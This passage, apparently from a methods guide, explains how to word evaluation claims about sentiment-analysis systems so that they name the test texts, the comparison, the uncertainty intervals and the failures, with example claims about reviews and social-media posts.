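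Published scores are also used this way outside psychotherapy. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), which describes a tool for studying how people discuss social groups, lists the benchmark results published by the creators of its ready-made sentiment models, including an accuracy of about 75% on film reviews for one model. The project ran new tests on held-out data for the models it built itself.

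### Wording the claim

A claim should name the texts, the comparison and the uncertainty. If the only test used reviews, a suitable wording is:

> On a random split of Amazon reviews with two classes, the new system is 0.7 points more accurate than the old one (95% interval 0.4 to 1.0, over five training runs each). Its accuracy on social-media posts is unknown.

The claim "the new system improves sentiment analysis" would be too broad for that result. The claim "the new system is more robust" would also be too broad if the extra test sets were film and restaurant reviews.

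A test on one random sample of posts supports a claim about the population behind the sample:

> On 1,100 random English posts about phones from one platform in October 2026, the new system classifies 73% correctly, the old one 70%, and a prompted language model 74%. The 95% interval for the new system's gain over the old one is 0.9 to 5.1 points.

The last sentence is inconvenient, but readers need it to decide whether to use the new system. The date matters too, because only a test on later posts could show whether the gain lasts.

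With several sets of posts, the claim can be broader, but it should still include the failures:

> The new system beats the old one by 1 to 4 points on four of five independently collected sets of posts from three platforms. On the fifth, which contains replies about politics, it is 2 points worse. On all five, it scores lower than a system trained on posts from the same set.
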